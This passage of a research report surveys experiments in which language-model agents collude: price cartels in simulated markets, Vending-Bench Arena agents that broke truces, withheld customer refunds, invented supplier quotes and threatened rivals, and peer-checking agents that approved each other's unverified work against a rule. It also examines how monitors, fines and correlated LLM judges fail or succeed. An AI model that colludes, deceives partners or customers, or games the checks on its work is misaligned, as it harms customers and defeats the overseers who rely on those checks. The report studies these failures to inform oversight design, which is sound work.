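| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | -0.04 | 0.32 | $1.55 | $2.27 | 3 of 20 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | -0.11 | 0.04 | $1.55 | $2.07 | 2 of 20 |
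| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | $1.41 | $2.08 | 5 of 20 |

Lee concludes that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two-model mixtures that included Gemini had a higher index than the corresponding uniform markets, while mixtures with Claude but not Gemini had a lower one.

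Lee attributes this to where prices start and when sellers stop changing them. Gemini opened at $3.00 in every run and Claude at $2.50. Prices then fell quickly for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped adjusting, so prices stayed near the level they had reached. Gemini's prices settled highest, and it kept its partners' prices up. Claude started lower, and DeepSeek pulled it down further by responding to 63% of new undercuts in the early rounds with its own price cut. In the market with one of each model, the single Gemini seller was outnumbered. This explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek's average opening price of $2.74 was higher than Claude's, so a high opening price is not enough to keep a market expensive. Lee could test the explanation by making the same sellers start from different prices.

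Mixing models looks better when judged by price than by the index. In all seven mixtures, the average price was lower than in the corresponding uniform markets, although by only 2 cents for Gemini and Claude. The index can rise while prices fall because profit peaks at $2.05 and drops on either side. Four Gemini sellers charged more than that on average, and four DeepSeek sellers charged much less. If a mixture of the two priced halfway between them, at $1.90, its index would be about 0.93. The actual mixture had an index of 0.73, so its high profit can be explained without assuming that Gemini made DeepSeek more collusive than averaging would.

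Whether mixing models helps customers depends on which sellers are replaced. Lee measured customers' benefit on a scale where 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 the competitive one. Gemini markets scored -0.19, DeepSeek markets 0.76 and markets mixing the two 0.32. Customers would therefore gain if two of four Gemini sellers switched to DeepSeek, and lose if two of four DeepSeek sellers switched to Gemini. The market with one seller running each model scored highest, at 0.94. Some of the other low prices could not last in a real market, since three of the Claude and GPT runs and two of the GPT and DeepSeek runs ended with prices below cost.

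Most of the individual differences in profit are uncertain. With seven mixtures to compare, one or two may look unusual by chance, and none of the seven effects remained significant on Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evidence is strongest for the market with one of each model. Its drop in the index was almost the same in two separate batches of runs, and it remained just significant on another test. But because Lee always used four sellers, that market also had fewer copies of each model than any other, so it is unclear whether prices fell because there were four models or because there was only one Gemini.

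### The leader earns less than its followers

In the mixture of Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. By the demand formula, the 6-cent difference gives each DeepSeek seller 27% more sales at a 7% smaller margin, for about 18% more profit. The same thing happened in other pairings, where DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with one seller of each model, although Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there.

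In this pattern, which economists call price leadership, one firm sets a high price, and the others charge slightly less and take more of the customers. Lee points out that a law holding the leader responsible for high prices would catch the firm that gained least of the three that colluded.

In the theory that Lee cites, a leader can accept the smaller profit because it would not do better as a follower. Gemini's behaviour fits this less well, because its sellers would have earned about 7% more profit in that round if they had matched DeepSeek's $1.79. DeepSeek might then have cut its price again, but Gemini seldom tried matching cuts. After round 30, it responded to only 22% of new undercuts with a cut in the next round, and Claude responded to 18%. The critical discount factor also fits these markets poorly, because it assumes that an undercut ends collusion permanently. The high prices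 may have lasted because the sellers had stopped experimenting.

GPT sellers kept changing their prices, and only 11 of the 100 runs with at least one of them settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without any. Lee argues that a GPT seller keeps moving a little towards its rivals' prices, and the rivals treat this as a signal and respond, which gives the GPT seller a new price to approach. But part of the result follows from the definition of settling. After round 30, GPT sellers changed their prices in 23% of rounds, or about 11 times in 50, so a single GPT seller would usually exceed the limit of five even if the others didn't respond. Failing to settle also isn't necessarily bad for customers, since Claude and GPT together charged much less than either did alone.

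The ranking of the models will probably not last, as Lee acknowledges. The experiment used only small models and one prompt, which belongs to the same family as the prompts in most earlier pricing experiments. Bichler and colleagues found that sellers' notes depended heavily on the information in the prompt. The notes discussed the rival's behaviour 96–99% of the time when the prompt included full price histories, but only 3–6% of the time when it included summaries and no rival prices. Sellers that run different models but receive the same prompt may therefore vary less than sellers in a real market.

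### A written ban and an enforced one

In Cournot competition, as in Huck and colleagues' markets, firms choose how much to produce instead of a price. If there are several products, firms can collude by producing less or by leaving some products to each other. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* found the same signs of collusion among six firms as among five.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied two firms that could each make two products. The first firm could make one product for $40 per unit and the other for $50, and the second firm's costs were reversed. As in an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), the price of each product was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it the two firms made. Competing firms would sell both products at $63.33 and earn about $1,444 each per round. If each firm made only its cheaper product and chose the most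 profitable amount, the price would be $70 and each would earn $1,800.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran firms on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. They did 15 runs per pairing, or 90 per condition, and scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product. Without any rule against collusion, mixing models did not reduce it. Pairs running the same model scored 3.0 on average, and pairs running models from different companies scored 3.2.

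In another condition, every prompt included a notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. The notice also warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but firms that disobeyed faced no penalty. The average score over all pairings barely changed, from 3.10 to 3.02. Two GPT-5 Mini firms scored 3.60 with the notice and 2.93 without it. Keppo and colleagues found that, in a pricing game, GPT-5 Mini did respond to an instruction not to collude. A seller in that game can obey by charging less, whereas a firm that makes mostly its cheaper product may appear to be doing ordinary business.

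The third condition added enforcement. After each round, a program with fixed rules checked the firms' output for specialisation, dominance of a product and suspiciously similar behaviour. A firm first received a warning. If the problem continued, it paid a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. In the worst cases, the program suspended the firm from the market. Firms could regain good standing by spreading their output across both products. The average score fell to 1.82, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. Pairs from the same company and pairs from different companies improved to about the same level.

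Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a condition: a penalty deters collusion if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the penalty's expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, dividing the market gains a firm $356 per round, and the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. The fine removes the gain if the program imposes it at least 57% of the time. The written ban carried no fine, so a firm that cared only about profit had no reason to obey it.

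The fines may not explain the whole improvement. Firms under enforcement also received a notice every round that gave their current status and advised them to diversify, which is more specific than a general ban. Comparing the three conditions cannot separate the effect of this advice from that of the fines. The program issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement, so the firms were often reacting to enforcement rather than avoiding it from the start.

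The scoring raises a more serious doubt, because specialisation is not always bad for customers. Firms in the experiment by Lin and colleagues often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Under Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' definitions, this would be severe collusion, but a total output of 85 gives a price of $57.50, which is below the competitive $63.33. The program also penalised firms for the same specialisation and dominance that determined their scores, so lower scores may partly reflect firms learning what the program measured. Their profits fell by 16% with enforcement, but fines could account for some of that. The program monitored neither price nor total output, so firms could in principle make both products, vary their output enough to avoid suspicion, and still produce too little.

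## Shop-running agents that can message each other: Vending-Bench Arena

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, can message each other, whereas most sellers in the pricing experiments had to infer each other's plans from prices or output. Each agent runs its own vending machine for a simulated year and can undercut its rivals or make deals with them. Andon Labs doesn't instruct the agents to collude or deceive. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, says that he and his co-founder at Andon Labs began in 2024 with a single machine because running a whole business seemed too ambitious. They wanted to know whether an agent could keep making sensible decisions over a long period.

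In the current single-machine version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates wholesale prices, sets retail prices and handles customer complaints. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists daily fees, hostile suppliers and delays among the difficulties. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and only the final bank balance counts towards the score, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. The Arena puts several agents in the same location, where they can email each other, trade goods and send money.

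### A floor of $2.15 and a price of $2.14

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised the others that they would all sell out in a couple of days at a profit. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

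Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with 2 for Sol and 1 for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which cites Andon Labs' own post. Vending Times gives the same numbers, but it was also reporting Andon Labs' results, so it is not an independent check. The table adds the final balances from TechFeed and the refunds from TechRepublic.

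| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final balance | about $7,400 | about $7,000 | about $3,200 |
| Broken truces, all runs | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Refunds paid to customers, six runs | $655 | $8.54 | – |

Opus 5 came second in the Arena. TechRepublic and Vending Times also give its balance there as $11,182, but that figure is its average over five runs of the single-machine version, as TechFeed reports.

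Withholding refunds saved Opus 5 very little. Sol paid about $109 in refunds per run and Opus 5 about $1.42, so paying at Sol's rate would have cost Opus 5 roughly 1.5% of its final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) because there was no clear penalty. It also invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers.

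Agents could complain to the simulation's management, but every complaint received the same automatic reply saying that management might or might not act, and it never did. In the condition that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use for enforcement, the chance of a penalty was therefore zero, so no threatened fine could have deterred anyone. The vague reply may have left agents unsure early in the year, but an agent that saw several complaints lead to no action had good reason to stop expecting penalties.

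### One score rewards the pact and its betrayal

Andon Labs notes that customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option. Suppose that 90 customers each buy one drink a day from three sellers, who pay $1.50 a bottle. If competition keeps the price at $1.55, each seller sells 30 bottles and makes a daily profit of $1.50. At the agreed price of $2.15, each makes $19.50. If one then charges $2.14, it can sell all 90 bottles and make $57.60, while the other two make nothing. An agent can therefore raise its final balance by joining the cartel, and raise it further by undercutting the other members.

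The agents' goal made cheating even more attractive. According to TechRepublic, each model's task was to make more money than the others. A cartel that every member respects can raise all three balances without changing the ranking, so an agent that cares only about winning gains most when its rivals keep the agreement and it doesn't. The contest also ends after a year, so on the last day an agent has no later sales to lose by cheating and no reason to honour any agreement for the sake of its score.

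A real betrayal may pay less than in this example because each machine holds a limited stock. If Sol was right that everyone would sell out at $2.15, undercutting earned it a cent less per bottle and helped only by letting it sell out and restock sooner. That promise may have been false, since Sol had a reason to make the deal sound attractive.

Sol's customers saved one cent. They would have saved more if the other sellers had responded with further cuts, but a cartel can break down while prices are still far above cost. Its collapse also isn't evidence that any member objected to fixing prices. The count of broken truces is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it would be zero both for an agent that refuses every cartel and for one that keeps every price-fixing agreement it makes. Judging how reliable Opus 5 was as a partner would also require the number of agreements it joined,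 because 11 breaches out of 12 would be very different from 11 out of 100.

Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and agreements to divide up the products.

### Who starts a cartel and who joins

In earlier rounds, collusion depended on which models took part. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel and finished behind both other models. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did.

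When customers choose the cheapest drink, one agent's refusal to fix prices matters a great deal. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 raised their prices together, GPT-5.5 could stay just below them and take their customers without breaking any agreement. This may partly explain why Fable 5 lost, but it also did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.7 in the single-machine version, where no rival could undercut it.

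Because five runs is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. Even allowing for this, its rate of emails about coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

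Some cartels lasted. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it, noted that the simulation did not forbid coordination, and agreed to a deal. It raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later recorded that the agreement had "held perfectly". It also threatened rivals with a price war if they strayed from the agreed prices, and told one that it and an ally had deeper reserves. Retaliation was hard to detect in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, where sellers responded only weakly to price cuts. Opus 4.8 put its threat in writing, although threatening a price war is easier than carrying one out.

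Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down a scheme, it usually seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for staying honest. Restraint based on avoiding consequences should weaken as an agent learns that management ignores complaints. To test this, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with a management that acts on them.

The agents' awareness that they are in a simulation makes all these results harder to interpret. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway", and the same thought could make price-fixing seem harmless. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Petersson acknowledges that it is unclear whether the simulation shows how an agent would treat real people. He proposes copying the records of a real AI-run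 business and continuing from there in simulation. He reports that agents show fewer signs of recognising the simulation when they start with a real history.

### Training that Anthropic removed

According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed its earlier models' misconduct in the Arena to training in business skills and training in resisting adversarial agents, meaning agents that try to cheat or manipulate the model. Anderson writes that the lying, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds disappeared when Anthropic removed both kinds of training for Opus 4.8. Petersson mentions only the removal of the business training.

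Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than other recent Claude models had. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in those models.

Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. The system card Anthropic published with Opus 4.8 confirms that weak resistance to adversarial agents was one of the model's failings, according to a post listed on Backlist, a site that collects links. The same training plausibly taught Claude both to spot a dishonest supplier and to behave like one.

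But the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 does not isolate the effect of that training. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its record of past events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget useful information. At a lower setting, Opus 4.8 earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. A model that manages its business badly may also find fewer chances to exploit its rivals. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to train two models that differ only in whether they received the disputed training.

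The misconduct soon returned. Twelve days after its post on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 had made false claims to suppliers and tried to gain power over rivals. Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic may have restored some of the training, or other training may have had the same effect. Sol's behaviour suggests that the cause is not unique to Anthropic.

Anthropic's general tests would not have predicted this sequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour, with better scores than Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 was the more honest of the two in Andon Labs' simulations. Both findings can be correct, because a model can behave well across a wide range of tests and still behave badly during a long contest for money.

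### Taking turns in a sealed-bid auction

In another experiment, language models could exchange messages while they traded in a sealed-bid auction. Each game had three buyers and three sellers and lasted eight rounds. The traders could see past trades but not each other's current offers. The market matched buyers with sellers, and each pair traded at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price. A seller who asked for $70 and was matched with a bid of $90 received $80.

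The prompt told each model to maximise its total profit. It described the model as an execution algorithm and said a separate system handled risk checks. It compared the message channel to WhatsApp and explained how to write to other traders, but it did not mention coordination and allowed the model to stay silent. All 13 models used the channel to form cartels in at least some games. Sellers agreed on minimum asking prices, and some arranged to take turns getting the best buyer.

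Sellers who agree only on a price floor can still gain by undercutting each other, and taking turns solves this problem. Suppose the sellers agree to ask for at least $70, each has costs of $60, and two of the buyers bid $93 and $80. A seller who asks for $70 and is matched with the $80 bid trades at $75 and earns $15. If the market matches the lowest asking price with the highest bid, as the sellers' messages suggest, that seller could instead ask for $69, trade with the other buyer at $81 and earn $21. A schedule lets each seller make the low offer in turn, and a seller who makes it out of turn risks losing later turns. A cartel should be easier to maintain in the auction than in the vending example, because cheating raises profit by 40% here but nearly tripled it there.

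The midpoint rule also allowed a seller to collude with a buyer. Even when the experimenters stopped sellers from messaging each other, one seller and one buyer privately agreed on an asking price of $40 and a bid of $64. The low asking price and high bid put both ahead of their competitors, but they traded at the midpoint of $52. They repeated the deal six times.

To measure collusion, the experimenters had OpenAI's o3 read each game's records and rate how illegal the conduct was on a scale up to 10. The share of games rated at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o.

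These percentages are good evidence that models will propose cartels without being prompted, but they are a poor measure of harm. The judge, o3, was also one of the contestants, and it could give a high score to a trader whose rivals ignored its proposal. The experimenters did not report a collusion index or count how often sellers kept their agreements, so we cannot tell from the results how much these cartels gained or whether they were more stable than those in the Arena.

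### What more agents would change

Neither experiment was designed to measure the effect of group size. The auction always had three sellers and three buyers. The Arena had four agents in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel, as Claude World describes. The later contests with Fable 5 and Opus 5 had three agents, but the models had also changed, so comparing them with the February run doesn't isolate the effect of group size. The February run does show that four agents can reach an agreement when they have a message channel, whereas the people in Huck and colleagues' four-firm markets had no such channel and didn't reach one.

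A cartel of every agent in a market may be harder to form as the market grows, because more agents have to agree. Suppose that a third of the available models start cartels, a third join them and a third refuse, like the three models in the Fable 5 runs. If each agent is drawn at random, a group of three has a 26% chance of containing at least one that starts cartels and none that refuses. For a group of ten, the chance is below 2%. The calculation assumes that a model's attitude is fixed, which may be wrong, since GPT-5.5 refused every cartel and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one. A single refusal would also do less damage to a cartel in a large market if the agent that refused soon ran out of stock.

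Arranging the deal would not be much harder with more agents, because one organiser can email nine rivals almost as easily as two, and the agents don't all need to negotiate with each other.

The deal would be harder to keep with more sellers. If customers buy only the cheapest drink, the critical discount factor rises from 0.67 with three sellers to 0.9 with ten.

Secret discounts would also be harder to trace with more shops. If a cheat takes 18 customers a day evenly from two rivals, each loses nine and will probably notice. Nine rivals would lose only two each, which they could mistake for a slow day. Even if they suspected cheating, each would have nine possible culprits instead of two and might punish the wrong one. Public prices would remove most of this difficulty, since everyone could see who was charging less.

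Some agents may avoid the problem by controlling their rivals' supplies. Fable 5 planned to make one competitor a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate that competitor's prices. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler. A wholesaler can make a separate deal with each shop, and the shops don't have to trust or even know about one another. With more shops, the wholesaler would have more customers and depend less on any one of them.

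More agents would also mean more potential informers, because each seller that a cartel harms has a reason to report it. In the Arena, their complaints would get the same automatic reply. If management investigated, it could see from the emails who had proposed a price floor and who had accepted it. It would be harder to establish who was responsible for a later price war, because each of ten sellers could claim that it had only responded to another seller's cut.

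## Agents paid to approve each other's work

In Vending-Bench Arena, a seller that complained about a cartel got only an automatic reply. A designer who cannot investigate every complaint can have the agents check one another, as banks do when they require a second employee to sign off a large payment. Mutual checking is easy to expand because each agent added to do the work can also check the work of others. But if agents earn more by approving work than by refusing it, two agents can both gain by approving each other's work without properly checking it.

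Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this problem with a game in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, pairs of language-model agents worked through sequences of ten tasks, such as testing Python code or querying a database. In each round, both agents did a task, exchanged messages, and then approved or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after checking the complete log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 1,000 characters per round, in messages of up to 200. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject everything, including good work.

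### Why approving pays

In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), agents earned points for accurate verdicts, not for approvals as such. An agent got 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work was right, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work was right. Approving earned more points than rejecting because the agents solved 85–94% of the tasks, so most of the work was correct. If 90% of the work is correct, two agents that approve everything would average 18 points each per round, and two that reject everything would average 2. If only one of them approves everything and the other rejects everything, each would average 10.

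Approving therefore raises an agent's own score by 8 points whatever its partner does, and raises its partner's score by 8 as well. A member of a price cartel has to resist a profitable price cut, but an agent in this game gains nothing by refusing to approve, so the two don't need an agreement to approve each other's work. An agent's only reason to refuse is its instruction to maximise its reward while complying with the rule.

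Shi and colleagues tested ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Both agents in a pair approved each other's unverified work in 66% of all rounds, and this became their normal practice in 79% of sequences. It happened at least once in 94% of sequences, but that is weaker evidence, because a pair with a 25% chance of doing it in each round would have a 94% chance of doing it at least once in ten rounds.

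The pairs came to ignore the rule in three ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated, and in 90% of trials they openly agreed to approve each other because the log would not fit. GPT-5.6 Luna agents more often imitated each other (62.5%). One agent took the risk and earned the bonus, and the other then lowered its standards. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually decided separately to ignore the rule (68%).

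Open agreement is collusion in the ordinary sense, and imitation fits the definition of tacit collusion. Parallel choice is harder to classify because two agents that each break a rule for their own reasons have not coordinated. The distinction matters for prevention, since a ban on deals in the chat might stop many of the Gemini pairs but would do nothing about the Claude pairs.

Points alone don't explain the results either. When the researchers paid Gemini 3.7 Flash just for approving, its collusion rate fell from 72% to zero, although an agent that cared only about points should have approved more. Rzeczpospolita argues that agents broke the rule only when they could justify doing so by the higher aim of judging the work correctly. That is plausible, but the newspaper reports this result for only one model.

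It is also unclear how much harm the approvals did, since about nine in ten would have been right. A checker is useful mainly for catching the errors in the remaining tenth, but one that approved everything would catch none and still collect most of the available points.

### After the reward ends

An operator who finds two agents approving each other's work without checking it could stop the bonus, punish unverified approvals or replace an agent. Cahyono tested these remedies in the same game with coding tasks and only two messages per agent in each round. For each of three models, 15 pairs played with the reward until they had approved each other twice. Cahyono saved each game at that point and resumed it several times, each time with a different change and usually for five more rounds. The table gives the share of those rounds in which both agents approved.

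| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One fresh agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
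| Two fresh agents, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| One fresh agent, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two fresh agents, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of their ten rounds, so the reward was necessary to start the behaviour. Once it had started, most pairs continued without the reward, even when they saw a notice at the start of every round that rewards had ended. The notice worked much better in a small trial where GPT-6 Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code. After reading it, they colluded in only 1 of 25 rounds.

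The penalty may have failed partly because it was too small. If 90% of the work is correct, a 10-point fine leaves two agents that approve each other with 8 points each, still more than the 2 they get if both reject. An agent that approves alone now averages 0 points, while the partner that rejects its work gets 10. The fine thus gives each agent a reason to break the arrangement, as in a price cartel, but the pair still profits from colluding unless the fine exceeds 16 points.

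Replacing one agent and ending the reward stopped mutual approval, because the new agent rejected everything. The remaining agent still broke the rule by approving unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. It was no longer colluding, since its partner always refused, but it seems to have learned that a summary is enough to justify approval.

If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned the same thing. Within five rounds, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one fresh agent had again approved each other twice, compared with 4 of 15 pairs with two fresh agents. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always relapsed, even when both agents were fresh.

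Collusion returned about as often when the newcomer ran a different model (77% of runs) as when it ran the same model (79% on average). As in Lee's pricing markets, the result depended on the combination of models. Collusion returned quickly when the newcomer ran DeepSeek, but it returned in fewer than half the runs that paired GPT-6 Luna with Gemini.

Deleting an agent's whole memory resets it, but deleting only part may not. GPT-6 Luna pairs stopped colluding when they lost only their past messages to each other. DeepSeek pairs kept colluding at almost the same rate whichever part Cahyono removed. In a smaller test, GPT-6 Luna agents that could remember only their last five rounds stopped colluding as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory. An operator could therefore wipe the checkers' memories after every task, but the checkers would also lose anything useful they had learned.

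Cahyono found that repairing the channel worked best. Once complete logs could get through, former colluders approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This is good evidence that they read the logs when they had them, but weaker evidence that the repair ended a habit of approving bad work, because they may never have had one. In a separate test without the repair, GPT-6 Luna colluders approved work in only 2 of 27 cases when the partner had sent a wrong answer and admitted that it might be wrong. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, they did not lie to protect their partner in any of 60 answers.

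These results suggest that the agents stopped following a rule that made them reject good work, then stayed lax after their reason for ignoring it was gone. That is a narrower fault than "collusion" implies. The persistence rates may also be too high for agents in general, since Cahyono resumed only games in which collusion had formed within ten rounds.

### Coalitions inside a larger team

Two agents that approve each other's work have no teammates to exploit. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied coalitions inside larger teams, whose members were supposed to maximise a joint reward. The teams divided up software tasks, scheduled meetings or moved patients and supplies between hospitals.

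To measure whether a coalition gained, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. Coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. For example, if the two coalition members in a six-agent team each have a regret of 1 point and the other four agents each have a regret of 4 points, the coalition advantage is 3.

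A positive advantage doesn't prove collusion, because two agents may have had an easier choice. Nakamura and colleagues therefore ran the same problems with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The prompts did not suggest colluding. A language model then rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the rating by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval was -0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it. Eleven of the 19 models showed some increase, and about half would do so by chance. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but often choose actions that don't serve the plan.

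The agents' prompt asked for the best joint result, so they had little reason to act on plans that would benefit two of them at the others' expense. Some of the supposed plans were also mild. In one, an agent told its partner which job it would take and suggested that they avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary teamwork. The experiment could not separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another channel, so the ratings may partly reflect the extra conversation.

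When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. Some teams were still protected because the colluding agents chose badly. Agents running Kimi K2, for example, gained little even when they chose first, although better choices were available. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 mini still gained a significant advantage in 50 paired tests. The researchers had picked that model because its earlier result was high, so the finding needs a fresh test.

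In the hospital team, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies met their goals more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments, a difference that counting colluders would not reveal.

Information from outside the coalition made collusion less effective in two tests. In one, Nakamura and colleagues had another language model read the private messages and report any deal on the public channel. For GPT-5.4 mini agents told to collude, this cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. In the other, some agents spread a false claim about a colleague's availability. Giving every agent the true record reduced belief in the claim from 8 of 40 cases to none.

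### What more checkers add

Suppose each checker approves faulty work with probability 0.8. If the checkers decide independently and all must approve, two let faulty work through 64% of the time, five 33% and ten 11%. Independence is a strong assumption, even for checkers with no reason to collude.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families as judges. The models decided how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other or contradicted it, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of the 51 may reflect ambiguous sentences rather than mistakes by the models, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained little of the overlap.

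The average correlation between two judges' errors, r, was 0.39. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k-1)r).

With a correlation of r = 0.391 between judges, nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges never raises the total above 1/r, which is about 2.6 here.

This formula describes the reliability of an average, so it does not directly give the chance that every checker approves. For two checkers, that chance is 0.64 + 0.39 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 70%. Larger groups need another assumption, so the last column of the table is based on the assumption that each piece of faulty work has its own chance of fooling a checker. These chances follow a beta distribution that gives every pair of checkers the same correlation.

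| Checkers who must all approve | Faulty work gets through, independent errors | Faulty work gets through, correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 70% |
| 5 | 33% | 56% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% |
| 100 | almost never | 23% |

Using judges from different model families reduces their shared errors somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so switching families helps more than changing the prompt. Its 21 judges were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

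These judges were not rewarded for agreeing. Checkers that share a bonus can learn to approve together, which would raise the correlation. If they approve in exactly the same cases, a hundred of them let through the same 80% of faulty work as one. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Cahyono tested more than two agents at a time, so it is unknown how quickly a larger group would reach that point.

The voting rule matters as much as the number of checkers. If each checker approves faulty work about 80% of the time, a majority of five independent checkers approves it 94% of the time, so adding lenient checkers under majority voting makes the system worse. Requiring every checker to approve avoids this but blocks good work. If each checker approves good work 95% of the time, ten independent checkers all approve it only 60% of the time.

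A larger pool can also help by separating partners. If two agents trade approvals and the designer assigns checkers at random, each checks the other's work one time in nine in a group of ten, and one time in 99 in a group of a hundred. This protects against traded favours, which depend on meeting the same partner. It would not stop Cahyono's former colluders, which kept approving strangers' work.

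### Paying members to report a coalition

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose giving colluders a reason to betray one another. Their scheme is for embodied agents, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins and gets it back if it behaves. The first member of a coalition to report it with valid evidence receives the other members' deposits, so the reporter earns one deposit for exposing a pair and nine for exposing a group of ten.

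Reporting pays if (n-1)D is at least as much as the member would earn by colluding. In the worst case that Liu and colleagues consider, the coalition takes all M tasks in the system, each with a profit of u, and every member earns Mu/n. The deposit must then be at least

D = Mu / (n(n-1)).

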